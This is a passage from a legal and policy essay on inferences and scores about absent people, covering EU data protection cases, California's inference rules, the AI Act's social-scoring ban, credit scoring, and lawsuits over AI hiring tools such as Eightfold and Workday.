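People could also challenge an unreasonable inference afterwards.

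The last justification would require the agency to produce figures it might otherwise never collect. Suppose it tries the program on 1,000 past lodgers, of whom 100 fell behind with the rent, and the program flags 60 of those 100 and 270 of the other 900. A flag raises the probability of arrears from 10% to 18%. The agency could truthfully advertise that the program nearly doubles its ability to pick out bad payers, but nine out of every eleven people flagged would have paid on time. A regulator or a rejected lodger who had both figures could argue about whether the inference was reasonable, though the answer would also depend on how much it matters to lose a room.

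Wachter and Mittelstadt acknowledge that the right they propose would have to be balanced against trade secrets, intellectual property, freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business. Trade secrets seem the easiest of these to accommodate. A company may have good reason to hide how its model works, but it can publish the model's error rate without revealing the design. The case is harder when the inference is itself the product, as with a firm that sells ratings of people, but even then, showing one person his own rating reveals little to competitors.

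Free expression is a more serious problem. The American law professor Eugene Volokh argued in 2000 that many privacy rules amount to a right to stop other people from speaking about you. People form and share opinions about each other without having to prove that those opinions are statistically reliable. The proposal largely avoids this objection when it applies to lenders, employers and letting agencies that process people in bulk. An assistant is harder to classify because a woman asking it about a dating match is having something close to a private conversation with a friend, while the company behind it is answering similar questions about a vast number of people.

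Justifying inferences in advance is also harder in practice for the company behind a general assistant than for the letting agency, which knows what it wants to predict. The company doesn't know whether the next user will ask about a lodger or a babysitter. It could still justify or rule out whole types of inference. For example, it could test how well its model detects lies in interview transcripts and, if the results are as poor as those in most published experiments, train the model not to give verdicts on honesty. That would achieve much of what Wachter and Mittelstadt want without anybody approving individual answers.

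Others will object to giving data protection authorities more to do. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) argues that the authorities have already interpreted the GDPR into a "law of everything". Deciding what makes an inference reasonable in housing, medicine and lending would take them further in that direction, and Wachter thinks the standards would have to vary by sector and need more research. For the lodger, a housing law specifying which questions a landlord may consider might be clearer than a general right to reasonable inferences. But such laws tend to cover only the grounds for a decision that legislators anticipated, which rarely include postponed video calls.

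### When the law leaves private users alone

Most people who ask an assistant about a date or a sister have no duties under the GDPR because of its *household exemption*, which excludes purely personal or household activity by individuals. Without it, regulators would have authority over what people write about others in diaries and private letters.

Two cases show where the exemption ends. In 1998 Bodil Lindqvist, a volunteer in a Swedish parish, made web pages introducing herself and 18 colleagues. She described their jobs and hobbies in a mildly humorous way, and mentioned that one had injured her foot and was working half-time. A Swedish court fined her. In 2003 the Court of Justice held that the remark about the foot was health data. It also held that the exemption covers private and family life, but not publishing information to an indefinite number of people on the internet.

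Someone kept attacking František Ryneš's family home in the Czech Republic, so he put up a camera, which also filmed the public path and the entrance to the house opposite. It recorded two people after a catapult shot broke a window, and he gave the recording to the police. One of the suspects objected to the filming. The Court held in 2014 that filming public space with such a camera was not a "purely" personal activity, even though Ryneš was only protecting his home.

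The exemption probably covers the woman who pastes her match's messages into an assistant and keeps the answer to herself, since the GDPR's preamble gives correspondence and online activity as examples. If she posts "ChatGPT says this man is dangerous" on a public page, with his name and photograph, she is in Lindqvist's position. A chat with three friends is presumably still private, but it is hard to say the same of a group of 50,000 strangers, even if a moderator has to approve new members.

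The manager does not qualify for the household exemption, because hiring is a professional activity. The homeowner is a borderline case, because the lodger would live in the home but pay rent, and the GDPR's preamble limits the exemption to activity with no professional or commercial connection. A cautious homeowner would assume that the GDPR applies.

That needn't stop the homeowner from checking a prospective lodger. The Court noted in *Ryneš* that the law also recognizes legitimate interests, such as protecting one's property and family. A homeowner has a legitimate interest in finding out whether a lodger can pay the rent, and asking for a reference is a modest way to do it. Asking an assistant to speculate about the lodger's mental health from four emails would be much harder to justify, because it reveals more about the lodger and is a worse way to find out whether they can pay.

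### What the AI company owes the absent person

The household exemption covers the user but not the company that provides the assistant. According to the GDPR's preamble, the regulation still applies to those who provide the means for processing personal data for household purposes. When a consumer uses an assistant, the company usually decides how to store the chats and whether to train on them. For at least those uses, that makes it a *controller*, the party with the main legal duties.

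Under one of these duties, a controller that obtains somebody's data from another source must normally tell that person within a month what it holds and why. Taken literally, this duty of notice would require the company to write to the lodger after the homeowner pasted in the lodger's emails. Sometimes it could, because a forwarded email often includes the sender's address. But it would first have to search private conversations for people to notify, and the notice would tell the lodger that the homeowner had been asking about him.

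The GDPR excuses a controller from giving notice where this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, provided that the controller takes other steps, such as publishing general information. An AI company can plausibly rely on this exception and describe in its privacy policy what it does with data about third parties. But the lodger has no particular reason to read the privacy policy of a service he may not use. He could ask the company for his data, but he would have to suspect that someone had pasted it in, and the company could reasonably worry that answering would expose the homeowner.

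The other duty is accuracy. A controller must take every reasonable step to ensure that personal data are accurate for the purpose they serve. In 2025 the campaign group noyb filed a complaint on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who had asked ChatGPT who he was. The answer included true details, such as his home town, and the false claim that he had murdered two of his children. A task force of EU data protection authorities had concluded in 2024 that people were likely to take ChatGPT's statements about individuals as factual, and that warning users about possible errors was not enough to satisfy the duty of accuracy.

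The duty helps the lodger less than it helps Holmen, because he can't disprove that he is "unreliable" the way Holmen could show that his children were alive. The duty would help him if the assistant had told the homeowner that he had refused a video call when he had only postponed it. Companies therefore have a legal as well as a moral reason to train assistants to describe conduct and attribute traits sparingly. A description of conduct can be right or wrong, and the company can test how often its model gets descriptions right.

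The applicant is better placed. If the manager uses an assistant under the firm's business account, the firm is normally the controller and the AI company is a *processor*, which handles the data on the firm's instructions. The applicant knows which firm interviewed her and can ask it directly for the notes and the assistant's assessment. If no human had a real say in rejecting her, a separate rule on automated decisions could also apply. The Court has extended that rule to credit scores in a case about the German agency SCHUFA. European law is therefore more useful to an absent person when an organization has judged them than when a private individual has.

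### California's answer

California has a clearer position on inferences. The California Consumer Privacy Act gives residents a right to know what personal information a business has collected about them. Its definition of personal information expressly mentions inferences drawn to create a profile of a person's preferences, characteristics, behavior, attitudes, intelligence or abilities. In March 2022 the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, published an opinion on whether this right covers inferences a business generates internally. Businesses could have argued that they hadn't "collected" information they had worked out themselves.

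Bonta concluded that the right covers inferences on two conditions. The business must have drawn the inference from one of the kinds of information listed in the law, and must have used that inference to create a profile of the consumer. His examples included "married", "homeowner" and "likely voter". The same rule applies when the business drew the inference from public records, even though the records themselves may be exempt.

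He also concluded that a business doesn't have to disclose the algorithm that produced an inference, but generally has to disclose the inference itself. A business that wants to withhold an inference as a trade secret must show that it is one. This supports the view that the trade secrets objection to Wachter and Mittelstadt's proposal is manageable, although Californians get only the inference and no justification for it.

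The opinion is harder to apply to an assistant. A saved profile that says a user is "anxious about money" looks like the kind of inference Bonta had in mind, but one sentence about a lodger in someone else's chat may not amount to a profile of the lodger. The law also applies only to businesses above a certain size or with large amounts of data, so the homeowner has no duties under it. The right to delete covers information that a business collected *from* the consumer, which leaves out much of what it inferred or got from others.

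An attorney general's opinion is advisory, although courts give it weight. The law itself has moved in the same direction, with an amendment in force since 2025 that clarifies that personal information can exist in an AI system that can output it. The federal credit reporting statute gives job applicants and tenants separate rights regarding reports that companies sell about them.

### What the Digital Omnibus would change

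While California has been adding protections, the EU has been debating whether to reduce its own. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments. Negotiators reached a provisional agreement in May 2026 on the half that deals with the EU's AI Act, according to Truth on the Market. The half that would amend the GDPR is still under negotiation and is not yet law.

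Several parts of the Commission's proposal would have affected absent people. Under its definition of personal data, information about an identifiable person would not necessarily have been personal data for a company that couldn't identify them. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus Package* reports that the proposal would also have let companies use special category data, with safeguards, where necessary for developing or operating an AI system. Because this exception covered operation, it could have applied when a user mentioned a colleague's health in a chat. *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus* notes that in February 2026 the EU's data protection authorities asked for a clearer definition of the exception's scope when an AI system handles sensitive data incidentally. An earlier, leaked draft would have restricted the special categories to data that directly reveal something sensitive,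 which would have overridden *OT*, but the Commission left that restriction out of its formal proposal.

The proposal also affected the rights an applicant would use. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, warned that organizations could refuse, delay or charge for access requests by claiming that they were abusive or excessive. It also objected to replacing the ban on automated decisions, which has limited exceptions, with a conditional permission. EDRi campaigns against the package, so its predictions may be pessimistic, but trade unionists have a similar concern. *Digitaler Omnibus* (Turki, 2026) reports on a European Trade Union Institute study which concludes that the proposal would weaken employees' data rights. Uber drivers, for instance, have used access requests to defend their rights at work.

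National governments have removed much of this. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed an early text from the Council of the EU, where the governments negotiate, because it dropped the new definition of personal data and the restructured rule on automated decisions. The Council agreed its negotiating position on October 21, 2026, and its *Digital rulebook* (2026) presents that position as a simplification of the rules. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* confirms that the position keeps the existing definition of personal data. However, the position includes provisions, with new safeguards, for using sensitive data to train AI models.

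Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* ("More AI training, less data protection"), adds that companies could train AI on personal data without consent if they have a legitimate interest, though people could object. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position. The right to object does little for an absent person unless the company also tells them that it has their data.

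The European Parliament has not yet agreed on its position, and negotiations with the Council can't begin until it does. noyb's *Ranking* counted more than 1,000 proposed amendments on data protection and online privacy. Rudl reported in October that Parliament expected to settle its position in February 2027. That may be optimistic, because *Digital Omnibus*, a December update from the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reports that Parliament has paused its talks after a dispute within its largest group, the center-right European People's Party.

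## Scoring borrowers and babysitters for trustworthiness

A judgment about someone's traits can also be a number. In 2018 a Californian start-up called Predictim began selling parents "risk ratings" of babysitters, which its software calculated from the sitters' posts on Facebook, Twitter and Instagram. In *Wanted*, a Washington Post article, Harwell describes how Jessie Battaglia ordered a scan of Malissa Nielsen, a 24-year-old sitter for her one-year-old son.

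Predictim rated Nielsen a "very low risk" for drug abuse, but gave her a risk score of 2 out of 5 for bullying, harassment, being disrespectful and having a bad attitude. It gave no reasons. "So why did she come in at a 2 and not a 1?" Battaglia asked. She had believed Nielsen was trustworthy, and the rating made her doubt it.

### What a babysitter could contest

Nielsen had almost no way to contest Predictim's check. Predictim needed a sitter's consent, but if she refused, it told the parent and emailed the sitter that the parent "will not be able to hire you until you complete this request". Nielsen agreed because she thought the parents would look through her accounts themselves. Predictim sent the results only to the parents, who didn't have to share them with her.

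Predictim didn't show parents the posts behind a rating except in the highest-risk cases, so even a sitter who saw her rating would rarely have known which post to explain. One mother whose sitter was flagged for possible bullying couldn't tell whether the software had found actual bullying or a line from a film.

Facebook, Twitter and Instagram soon blocked much of Predictim's access, saying its scans broke their rules on surveillance and data privacy. Predictim said it would continue and add sitters' blog posts to its analysis. But it then suspended the service and offered refunds, as Harwell reported in *AI start-up that screens babysitters halts launch, citing heavy backlash*.

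The platforms' objection would have applied even to accurate ratings, and there was no good evidence that Predictim's were accurate. Its co-founder, Sal Parsa, defended the service by pointing out that a search for abusive babysitters turns up hundreds of results. Those results show that some sitters are dangerous, but not how many, or whether their posts reveal it. Suppose 1 sitter in 1,000 is dangerous, and a program flags 80% of the dangerous ones and 5% of the others. Among 10,000 sitters, it would flag 8 dangerous ones and about 500 harmless ones, so a flagged sitter would have a 1.6% chance of being dangerous.

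A parent might still reasonably choose somebody else over a 1.6% risk, because the possible harm is terrible and other sitters are available. But if every parent used the same program, the same 500 harmless sitters would keep losing work. Parents can protect their children without singling anyone out, for example by calling families the sitter has worked for and staying home for the first afternoon.

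Rating several traits at once makes a sitter more likely to get an unfair mark. If a program rates four traits, and each rating has an independent 10% chance of being wrongly raised, 34% of blameless sitters will get at least one bad mark (1 − 0.9⁴). The 2 that Battaglia asked about may have been an error of this kind.

### When a score counts as a decision

SCHUFA, a private German credit agency, predicts how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the predictions to banks and other businesses. It assumes that each person will behave like others with similar characteristics. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in court papers as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. OQ asked the agency what data it held on her and told it to delete the entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a rough account of its method, but kept the factors and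 their weights secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

This mattered because Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Automated processing includes *profiling*, the use of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as reliability, behavior or performance at work. SCHUFA's scoring was plainly profiling, so the dispute was mainly about who had made the decision.

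In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it. The referring German court had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes that this was the Court's first opportunity to interpret Article 22.

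The Court wanted to close a gap. If the bank alone had made a decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have owed OQ the explanation that the GDPR requires for automated decisions. The bank would have owed her one, but couldn't have given it, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

Such scoring is now unlawful in the EU unless it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorizes it, or the person explicitly consents. The safeguards must include the person's right to have a human intervene, give their own view and challenge the decision. The rule applies when a bank relies strongly on a score, but how strongly is less clear. It clearly covers a bank that refuses 98 of every 100 low scorers, but may not cover one that refuses 60 after reading every applicant's payslips.

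### The explanation a person is owed

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a woman known as CK a contract costing €10 a month, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that she couldn't be relied on to pay. When she asked why, the agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her, including a score, suggested that her credit was very good.

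An expert appointed by a Viennese court thought that CK should get her data, the formula and the value she was given for each factor. The expert also thought she should get a list of other scores from the surrounding year, so that she could check whether the agency had told her the truth.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), by contrast, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a form she could understand. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough. The agency might instead tell her how far different data would have changed the result, for example that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one. If the score it had shown her differed from the one it had used, it also had to explain the difference.

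If the agency claimed its method was a trade secret, it had to give the disputed information to a court or regulator, which would decide how much CK could see. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that a country can't have a general rule putting trade secrets first.

An explanation of this kind can expose a mistake, but it doesn't show that the method is any good. If CK learned that she would have passed had she been ten years older, she would understand the refusal but still have reason to object. Wachter and Mittelstadt's proposed right to reasonable inferences would go further by making the agency justify its use of age.

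SCHUFA's new score shows how hard it is to make such a system transparent. The score, in use since March 2026, is based on 12 criteria (Hartmann 2026, *Schufa*) and ranges from 100 to 999 (*Bis zu 999 Punkte*, "Up to 999 points"). According to Hesse (2026), in *Neuer Schufa-Score* ("New Schufa score"), the previous score used about 100 criteria, and SCHUFA wanted consumers to be able to follow the new calculation. But reporters from the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung found that SCHUFA also uses other models, including one for mortgages. ntv's *Bericht* (2026) ("Report") calls the scores from these models invisible.

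Rhein-Zeitung's *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz* (2026) ("Schufa defends new score against criticism of its opacity") reports that SCHUFA rejected the criticism. Still, a borrower who fully understands the published score may not know what her bank saw, which was also CK's problem. German courts are still deciding how much SCHUFA must explain. On October 21, 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice overturned the judgments in four such disputes and sent the cases back to Dresden, according to ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) ("Information about the Schufa score").

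### Seven out of ten for trust

Suppose the homeowner asks an assistant to rate the lodger's trustworthiness, and it answers "7 out of 10". That score doesn't correspond to any known rate of good behavior, because the assistant doesn't find out how the lodgers it rated turned out. The homeowner might take it to mean a 30% chance of trouble, when perhaps only 10% of all lodgers cause any. A credit agency, by contrast, can check its predictions against what people later did. If it gave 10,000 borrowers a 97% chance of repaying, about 9,700 of them should have repaid.

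The assistant can't reliably explain the number either. If the homeowner asks, it will probably mention the postponed video call, but this may be a plausible reason it came up with afterwards rather than the "procedure actually applied". The homeowner could learn more by removing the call from the emails and asking for a rating several times in new conversations. If the average rose from 7 to 8.5, the call evidently affected the rating, though perhaps it shouldn't have.

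Whether the rating resembles SCHUFA's in law depends on how it is used. A letting agency that had an assistant rate every applicant and rejected everybody below 7 would be in a very similar position to the banks in OQ's case. Having an employee click "reject" wouldn't help much, since the banks formally made their own decisions too. The gap that worried the Court could also return, because the agency wouldn't know how the model had arrived at a 6, and the AI company wouldn't know that anyone had been refused a flat because of it.

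The resemblance is much weaker if the homeowner calls the lodger's last landlord, talks to the lodger and then makes up their own mind. This depends on whether the homeowner would really go against the score. People who ask for a verdict often follow it, as most people who bought one did in von Schenk and colleagues' lie-detection experiment.

The case of the woman with the dating match is even less like SCHUFA. Declining a date is her own decision, it has no legal effect on him, and the household exemption covers her use of his messages. She doesn't owe him an explanation for saying no, whether or not she used an assistant. But a rating of him would be as poorly founded as the lodger's, so an assistant still has good reason not to give her one.

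### The ban on social scoring

People often associate social scoring with governments that rate their citizens, but the ban in Article 5(1)(c) of the EU's AI Act also covers companies. It has applied since February 2025. It concerns AI systems that evaluate or classify people over a period of time, based on their social behavior or on personal characteristics that are known, inferred or predicted. Such a system is illegal if the resulting score leads to either of two kinds of bad treatment:

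- treatment in a social setting unrelated to the one the data came from
- treatment that is unjustified, or out of proportion to what the person did

The European Commission's guidelines give examples of both. A welfare agency may not look for fraud by considering whether claimants have an internet connection or how they behave on social platforms. A city may not withdraw benefits from residents it considers untrustworthy because they returned library books late or put their rubbish out on the wrong day. A score can be a label as well as a number, so replacing "3 out of 10" with "unreliable" wouldn't avoid the ban. Adding a human reviewer wouldn't avoid it either if the AI's output still played an important enough part.

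Much ordinary scoring remains legal. Lenders may score customers on their income, spending and debts, and an insurer may charge more when a device in the car shows that the driver speeds. The ban also doesn't cover passengers' ratings of a driver, unless an AI system combines them with other information to evaluate the driver in a way that meets the conditions above. It usually won't cover a single rating based on one narrow setting either, because the Act's ban applies only to evaluations over "a certain period of time".

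Predictim would probably have broken this law. It scored sitters using years of their posts, many written for friends, and a low score could lose a sitter her job. The company could have replied that bullying is relevant to looking after children. That would be convincing for a post about hitting a child, but much less so for a "bad attitude" inferred from a teenager's sarcasm.

The ban is unlikely to apply to the lodger's four emails, because they are about renting a room and the homeowner would use the rating to decide about that same room. It might apply if the homeowner pasted in five years of the lodger's posts about parties and politics, asked for a trust score and turned him away because of it. The AI Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional activity, but the Commission counts any activity that regularly brings in money as professional, so a homeowner who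 collects rent every month might not be exempt. A parent hiring a babysitter probably would be exempt, but the company selling the ratings would not.

The Commission also expects AI companies to guard against foreseeable banned uses of general-purpose chatbots and to exclude those uses in their terms. OpenAI's *Complying with the EU AI Act’s Prohibited Practices Requirements* tells both individual users and businesses not to assign prohibited social scores.

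The boundary is still uncertain. The European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) describes the guidelines as non-binding and leaves final interpretation to the Court of Justice. When the Future of Privacy Forum reviewed the ban in *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, no regulator had announced any action under it.

### Why strangers need reputations

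Rules against scoring can also do harm, because people find it hard to cooperate when they know nothing about each other. Suppose 1,000 people each want to borrow €100 for a year. 800 are careful, and 2% of them will default. The other 200 are risky, and 42% of them will default. In total, 100 people will pay nothing back. A lender who can't tell the two groups apart must charge everybody about 11% interest to break even, since the 900 who repay have to cover the losses on the other 100. If the lender could tell them apart, it would need to charge the careful borrowers only about 2%.

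Records also give people a reason to behave well. Someone who skips a €200 bill keeps €200, but pays an extra €250 a year if this adds 5 percentage points to the interest on a later €5,000 loan. Without records, lenders would still judge people, perhaps by their accent or by whether the lender knew their family, so a good reputation is most valuable to honest people without connections.

This hurts the risky borrowers. The lender would have to charge them about 72% interest to break even, so it will probably refuse them all, including the 116 who would have repaid. Some of the defaults in the records will have followed an illness or a lost job. These harms are real, but they don't make all evidence equally unfair. The German statute in OQ's case let agencies count an unpaid debt only under certain conditions, for example if a court had confirmed it or the debtor had admitted it. Agencies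 could also count a debt if the debtor had been sent two written reminders and warned that a credit agency might be told, and had not objected.

| | Unpaid debts | Tone in old posts |
|---|---|---|
| What it is used to predict | Whether the person will pay other debts | Whether the person will be kind to a child |
| What others can check | The amount and the due date | The words, but often not whether they were a joke |
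| Chance to object beforehand | Often, under the German rules | None with Predictim |
| How to get a better score | Pay on time | Post less, or more blandly |

The last row matters because a score changes how people behave. A credit score encourages people to pay their debts, which is good. But if babysitters worry about how software will interpret their jokes, they will be more guarded with their friends without taking better care of children. Predictim's scans could cover most of the youngest sitters' lives.

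Credit scores don't always have the advantages in the table. CK's assessment used social and demographic data, which reflect the groups she belonged to more than whether she paid her bills. And old posts are occasionally excellent evidence. If a sitter has written that she leaves toddlers alone in the bath, an assistant should quote the post to the parent, with its date, rather than give a rating of 4 out of 5, which would hide what the parent most needs to know. The parent can then judge whether it was a joke and ask her about it.

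If the homeowner asks for a trust score, the assistant can suggest a reference from the lodger's last landlord instead. It covers relevant conduct, and the lodger will know the homeowner is asking for it. A lodger who has just left his parents' home won't have one, but a relative may agree to cover the rent if he can't.

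## Profiling job applicants

In July 2025, Sruti Bhaumik, who had managed projects for more than ten years, applied to Microsoft for a job on its responsible AI programs. She received an automated rejection two days later. That December, PayPal turned down Erin Kistler, a product manager with 19 years' experience. Both women believe that software from Eightfold AI scored them without their knowledge.

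On January 20, 2026, the women sued Eightfold in California. In *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, they argue that a hiring score is legally the same kind of thing as a credit report, so applicants have a right to see it and dispute it. The case is unusual because they don't claim that the software discriminates.

### What Eightfold allegedly collects

Kistler and Bhaumik (2026), in *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act*, allege that Eightfold adds outside information to an applicant's résumé, including social media profiles, location data and records of internet and device activity. They make the allegations about their own data "upon information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for claims they believe but can't yet prove. Other parts of the complaint quote Eightfold's documents, including its privacy policy, which names LinkedIn and the programmers' sites GitHub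 and Stack Overflow as sources and covers inferences about applicants' attitudes, intelligence and aptitudes.

The software produces a Match Score from 0 to 5, in half-point steps, and ranks the applicants by it. The complaint takes its account of the method from a post by an Eightfold engineer:

1. A language model compares the meaning of the résumé with that of the job description. It can therefore match a machine learning engineer at a finance start-up with an advertisement for a data scientist at an insurer.
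2. The software calculates more specific factors, such as how many of the required skills the applicant has, whether the job is a likely next step in her career, and how closely she resembles the hiring manager and the firm's best employees.
3. It combines these factors into a prediction of her "likelihood of success", based on tens of millions of past applications with known outcomes.

The model's predictions depend heavily on what counts as success. Eightfold's marketing, as quoted in the complaint, lists interviews, offers and hires among the outcomes. A model trained on those outcomes learns whom employers chose, and those people may not have done the job well. Suppose two colleges have equally able graduates, but recruiters interviewed 20% of applicants from the first and 10% from the second. If interviews count as success, the model would learn that graduates of the first are twice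 as likely to succeed. Comparing applicants with high-performing employees may add some information about performance, but the same recruiters chose those employees.

The law firm Akin says in *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) that Eightfold's platform labels applicants as "team player" or "introvert" before a human reviews their applications. These labels attribute traits to applicants, who can't object to labels they never see. But no court has yet found that Eightfold applied such labels to anyone or collected the data described in the complaint.

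### The rights that come with a consumer report

Congress passed the Fair Credit Reporting Act in 1970 because companies kept files on people that covered much more than their debts. According to Kistler and Bhaumik, the bill's sponsor, Senator William Proxmire, described a company whose files on 45 million people included details of their drinking and adultery, drawn largely from conversations with neighbors. In its report on the bill, the Senate complained that people who didn't know about such a file had no chance to tell their side of the story.

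The Act therefore defines a *consumer report* broadly, as a communication from a consumer reporting agency that bears on matters such as a person's character, reputation or "personal characteristics", and that somebody uses or expects to use in deciding on credit, insurance or employment. A *consumer reporting agency* is a business that, for a fee, regularly assembles or evaluates information about people to supply such reports to others.

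If Match Scores are consumer reports, applicants have rights at several stages:

| Stage | What the applicant could expect |
|---|---|
| Before the employer gets the report | A separate document telling her about it, and a request for her permission |
| Before the employer rejects her because of it | A copy of the report, a description of her rights and time to respond |
| After the rejection | A further notice that the report counted against her |
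| At any time | Access to what the agency holds on her and where it came from |
| If something is wrong or incomplete | An investigation by the agency and a correction |

Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations* (2026) explains that the agency must also get employers to certify that they will comply.

These rights would help most with factual errors. If Bhaumik scored 2.5 because the software missed her master's degree, she could have the omission corrected, but there may be nothing to correct if the reason was that her career doesn't resemble the hiring manager's. Nowak similarly couldn't use data protection law to improve his examination marks. The Act also lets agencies withhold "risk scores or predictors" from people who ask for their files, so Eightfold might not have to show her the score. The copy from the employer would probably be more useful,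 because the employer must send the report it used.

The case worries the industry because the damages could be large. A company that willfully violates the law can owe each person between $100 and $1,000, even if the person can't prove a loss. If it did this to a million applicants, it would owe at least $100 million.

### Eightfold's defense

According to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026), Eightfold argues that it makes software which employers build into their own systems for internal use, and that the Act doesn't cover software for analyzing information that applicants provided. The company also disputes the facts, saying in TechSpot's *Lawsuit targets AI hiring systems used by Microsoft and Salesforce*, "We do not scrape social media and the like." Some of this disagreement may be about words, since a public LinkedIn profile could count either as social media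 or as something the applicant chose to share.

If Eightfold only processes information the employer already has, its product resembles a rented spreadsheet program, and the maker of such a program isn't considered a credit agency. If Eightfold adds facts about the applicant from elsewhere, it is doing what Proxmire's agencies did, except that it gets the facts from websites instead of neighbors. The hardest case falls between these two, when the software uses only the applicant's own résumé but learned to score it from other people's careers.

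In 2024 the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued guidance that the Act could cover a company that generated scores with data from public sources or other employers. The Trump administration rescinded the guidance in May 2025, according to FindLaw, but the Act didn't change. The plaintiffs' argument is strongest if Eightfold collected outside facts about them, because they could check and correct those facts, while a right to dispute strangers' career histories would help them little.

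TechTarget's *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026) argues that legislators should settle the matter, and that courts shouldn't stretch a decades-old law to do it. The plaintiffs can reply that legislators already included employment and personal characteristics in that law when they passed it in 1970.

Eightfold had the case moved to federal court, where Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers heard arguments on the company's motion to dismiss on August 4, 2026. She hadn't ruled by early September, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026). If she lets the case continue, she will have decided only that the alleged conduct would be illegal if it happened.

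### Workday and the charge of discrimination

In *Mobley v. Workday*, a discrimination case that began in 2023, Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's software disadvantages applicants because of race, age and disability. Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at firms that used the software and got none of them. A discrimination case and a case under the Fair Credit Reporting Act could easily come out differently for the same product. Publishing everything about a discriminatory score would not make it legal, and a company could still break the Fair Credit Reporting Act with an accurate, unbiased score if applicants never learned of it.

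Workday first argued that it only supplies software and that employers do the hiring. Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that the court let Mobley sue Workday as an "agent" of those employers because they had plausibly delegated rejecting and advancing candidates to it.

Epstein Becker Green describe two rulings that Judge Rita Lin made in 2026. In March she rejected Workday's argument that the federal age discrimination law protects only employees, not applicants, from *disparate impact*, which is harm to a protected group from a practice that looks neutral. In June she held that California's discrimination law may cover Workday's tools even when the job is in another state, since the plaintiffs allege that Workday designs and runs the tools in California. She also let one plaintiff argue that the software treats gaps in employment,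 which often follow medical leave, as a sign of disability. Workday won on some other points in the June order (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*).

None of these rulings found that Workday discriminated against anyone. On November 10, 2026, the company asked Lin to stop applicants from suing as a group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that more than 15,000 people had joined the age claim, and that Workday says there is no evidence its AI scored them. Workday also points out that each employer turns on and sets up the features separately. This is a fair objection to treating all the applicants alike, but secrecy also matters in a discrimination case, because applicants can hardly prove that a tool scored them if nobody told them about it.

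### A test that resembles a diagnosis

On October 6, 2026, the ACLU (2026), a civil liberties group, asked California's Civil Rights Department to investigate Criteria Corporation, which sells hiring tests. The complaint focuses on Emotify, a test of "emotional intelligence" in which applicants match facial expressions to emotions. The ACLU says the test closely resembles tests that clinicians use to diagnose autism. The department hasn't found that Criteria broke the law.

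Federal and California law prohibit employers from asking about disabilities or requiring medical examinations before making a conditional job offer. Until then, they may ask only whether the applicant can do the work. The ACLU argues that Emotify is probably a medical examination, whatever it is called, because it is likely to reveal information about a disability.

A test can be unfair to autistic people even if it can't reliably identify them. Suppose 20 of 1,000 applicants are autistic, and 12 of those 20 fail the test, along with 196 of the other 980. Only 6% of the people who fail are autistic, so an employer who treated failure as a sign of autism would nearly always be wrong. But autistic applicants fail three times as often as everyone else.

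Criteria's best defense would be evidence that the test predicts job performance. Such a link is plausible for a counselor, who has to notice when a client is upset, but much less so for an accountant. Research on facial expressions also gives reason to doubt that the emotion the test scores as correct is always right.

### How well hiring methods predict performance

The standard way to evaluate a hiring method is to measure how closely applicants' scores correlate with their later performance, usually as rated by their supervisors. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett et al., 2022) revised the main estimates of these correlations and found the highest for structured interviews. These interviews ask every applicant the same questions about the job, and the interviewer scores each answer on a scale written in advance.

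The last column of the table gives the chance that someone who scores above average will also perform above average, assuming scores and performance both follow a bell curve. If scores were unrelated to performance, the chance would be 50%.

| Method | Correlation with performance | Above-average scorers who perform above average |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.42 | 64% |
| Test of job knowledge | 0.40 | 63% |
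| Sample of the work | 0.33 | 61% |
| Test of cognitive ability | 0.31 | 60% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.19 | 56% |
| Questionnaire on conscientiousness | 0.19 | 56% |
| Questionnaire on extraversion | about 0.10 | 53% |

Many of these figures are much lower than older ones. An influential review from 1998 gave 0.51 for cognitive ability and 0.38 for unstructured interviews. The difference comes from a statistical correction. A firm can measure performance only among the people it hired, and if they all scored well on a test, the test will seem to predict performance less well than it does. Researchers therefore raise the correlation. But in many of the studies, the people tested were existing employees whom the firm hadn't chosen by that test, so the correlations needed little correction. Sackett and colleagues think earlier researchers raised them too far, but In-Sue Oh, Huy Le and Philip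 Roth replied in 2023 that the new corrections are too small.

Even the best method leaves a lot of room for error, and results for structured interviews varied widely. Still, the ranking is useful because it shows that asking about the job in an organized way works better than forming an impression of the person.

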